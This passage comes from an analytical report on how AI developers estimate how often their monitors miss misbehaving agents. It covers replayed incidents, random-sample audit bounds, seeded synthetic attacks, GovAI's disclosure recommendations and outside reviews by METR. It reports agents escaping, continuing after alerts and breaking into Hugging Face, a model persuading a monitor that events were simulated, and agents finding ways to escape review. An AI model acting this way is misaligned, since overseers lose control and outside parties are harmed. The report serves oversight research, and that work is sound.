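OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the replay is good evidence that they would catch a repeat and weaker evidence that they would catch something new.

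The replay also ends when the alert goes out, so it does not measure what people do in response. On 27 June, the agents carried on even after people had received an alert, investigated it and correctly identified the source.

### What a clean random sample can prove

Known incidents can't reveal how many unknown ones there are. The simplest way to estimate that number is to audit a random sample of the activity that no monitor flagged. If a share *p* of it is malicious, the chance that *n* random audits all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* audits find nothing, the organisation can be 95% confident that:

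*p* < 3/*n*

If a team audits 300 unflagged actions and finds none malicious, the true rate of malicious actions among them could still be as high as 1%. A team that can do fifty audits a week would need all of them for six weeks to establish even that. In the worked example, with about a million unflagged actions a week, 1% would be 10,000 malicious acts. Lowering the bound to ten per million would take 300,000 clean audits, or about 115 years at the same pace. Even that bound would be too high to judge the monitor in the example, which misses only one malicious act per million actions. A bound that low would require three million clean audits.

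The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they open. If they recognise only a share *r* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). With the 80% assumed in the worked example, the bound after 300 clean audits is 1.25%.

A random sample would almost certainly have missed the four incidents that Anthropic's search found. The incidents involved seven test runs. If each run is one of the 481 million transcripts, a random sample of 300,000 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. With no bad transcripts in the sample, the bound of ten per million would have been correct, but it would have allowed for up to 4,810 bad transcripts in the full set.

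OpenAI's automated check of a random 5% of unflagged traffic can give a much tighter bound on the rate of missed cases. If 500,000 of these checks find nothing and the checking model detects every real case, the rate is below six per million. If the model detects only a tenth of the cases that the first-stage classifiers miss, because it tends to miss the same ones, the bound is 60 per million.

Human review of random samples is more informative when the group sampled is small and important. Suppose agents can change security settings in 2,000 sessions a week. If 300 audits of these sessions find nothing wrong, the team still knows only that the rate of bad sessions is below 1%, but 1% of 2,000 is only 20 sessions, while 1% of a million actions is 10,000. Auditing this group every week also tightens the bound over time if the models and their tasks stay much the same, but a new model makes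 the old audits much less useful.

A sample cannot include activity that left no record or that the organisation forgot to list. A random sample of the original 141,000 could not have included Anthropic's missing set of transcripts.

### Attacks planted at the start of the process

Because real cases are rare, developers mostly measure recall with seeded cases, called synthetic attacks. The 3/*n* rule also applies to these tests. Anthropic's February monitor caught all 37 of the simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, but it could still miss up to about 8% of similar attacks.

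Suppose a developer plants 100 synthetic attacks among its agents' ordinary activity and follows each one through the whole process. The monitor flags 91, later filters keep 64 of those, 40 reach a person and reviewers escalate 32. The developer could truthfully report that its monitor catches 91% of attacks, although about two thirds of the attacks led to no action. Following every case would also show the developer that the filters and the review budget each lose far more attacks than the monitor does, and therefore what to work on next. With 100 cases, the final figure of 32% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points.

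GovAI's main criticism of the developers is based on this difference. It objects that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. It also considers OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports uninformative if employees catch only the obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that developers publish four figures and make their synthetic attacks realistic. The table compares these recommendations with what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed.

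| Recommendation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of activity monitored, by type of use | 0.02% to 100%, depending on the type | All internal use with tools |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person | Four of five in one exercise | No figure |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No figure | No figure |
| Report the time from attack to detection | About seven months for one real incident | 11 days for one real incident and 15 minutes for another |
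| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Mostly artificial cases, with a few edited real sessions | Recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts |

The third line matters most for a comparison with security teams, because neither company has published a measure of how well its reviewers judge what they read. This measure would also be one of the easiest to collect, since a developer that already plants attacks only has to record what the reviewer decides.

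OpenAI publishes less about its monitors' recall than Anthropic does. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October account contains no detection rates, although it reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two smaller models. OpenAI concedes that part of this lead came from writing the monitor's instructions with Sol in mind.

Making tests realistic is the hardest recommendation to follow. OpenAI warns that models are getting better at spotting synthetic data, and that a test environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A monitor could detect the same clues and flag a planted attack because it looks planted.

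The people who write the attacks can also test only the situations they think of. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, which is roughly the situation in which Mythos 5 went wrong. A set of attacks written to look like deliberate sabotage would probably not have revealed that a monitor could be persuaded that events were simulated, because the culprit has to sound sincere to persuade it.

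Outsiders can help find what monitoring misses because they don't share the developer's assumptions. METR (2026) spent three weeks in March testing Anthropic's monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, though none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. The exercise also produced transcripts containing hidden attacks, which Anthropic can use as test cases.

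### Assessments by outsiders

METR and Redwood Research ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI in the summer and found several ways for an agent to escape review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises the review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of its monitoring or training. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version of the report also led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

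METR's doubt about the method is more relevant to missed cases than its agreement with the conclusion. If the models are safe mostly because they lack ability, a clean record is little evidence that the monitoring works, and the next model could be capable enough to cause harm without any change in the number of alerts.

These reviews are short, and the developer controls access. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could say that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR's new agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and covers transcripts outside the period of the known incidents, so METR could find cases that Anthropic has not found.

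### What each field discloses

The best accounts of missed human insiders come from official inquiries. The inspectors who investigated Hanssen and Teixeira worked for the government but outside the units that had failed, and they could interview staff and read internal records. The Air Force disciplined 15 people after Teixeira's leaks. But each inquiry covers a single case, and only after it has become a public disaster, so it can establish why that insider went unnoticed but not how many others did.

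Insider programmes rarely publish their recall. A company that revealed which thefts it tends to miss would help thieves avoid detection, and it would also have to admit the thefts. Google's published test of Facade is an exception, but it was a planned exercise that involved no real crime.

AI developers have been more open about numbers. Within about six weeks of discovering its agents' involvement at Hugging Face, OpenAI published a timeline that includes its staff's mistaken decision to let the tests continue. Anthropic reported that its first search and one of its new monitors had failed. A bank that had missed an employee's fraud would probably not disclose as much. But the developers wrote these accounts themselves and chose which tests to report, whereas neither the FBI nor Target controlled the final account of what it had missed.

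The Next Web observes that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about one. A developer that searches 481 million old transcripts may therefore incur duties that a competitor avoids by searching less. Requiring developers to publish their recall on planted attacks would reduce that advantage, since a company would have to report a poor score even if it had never found a real case.
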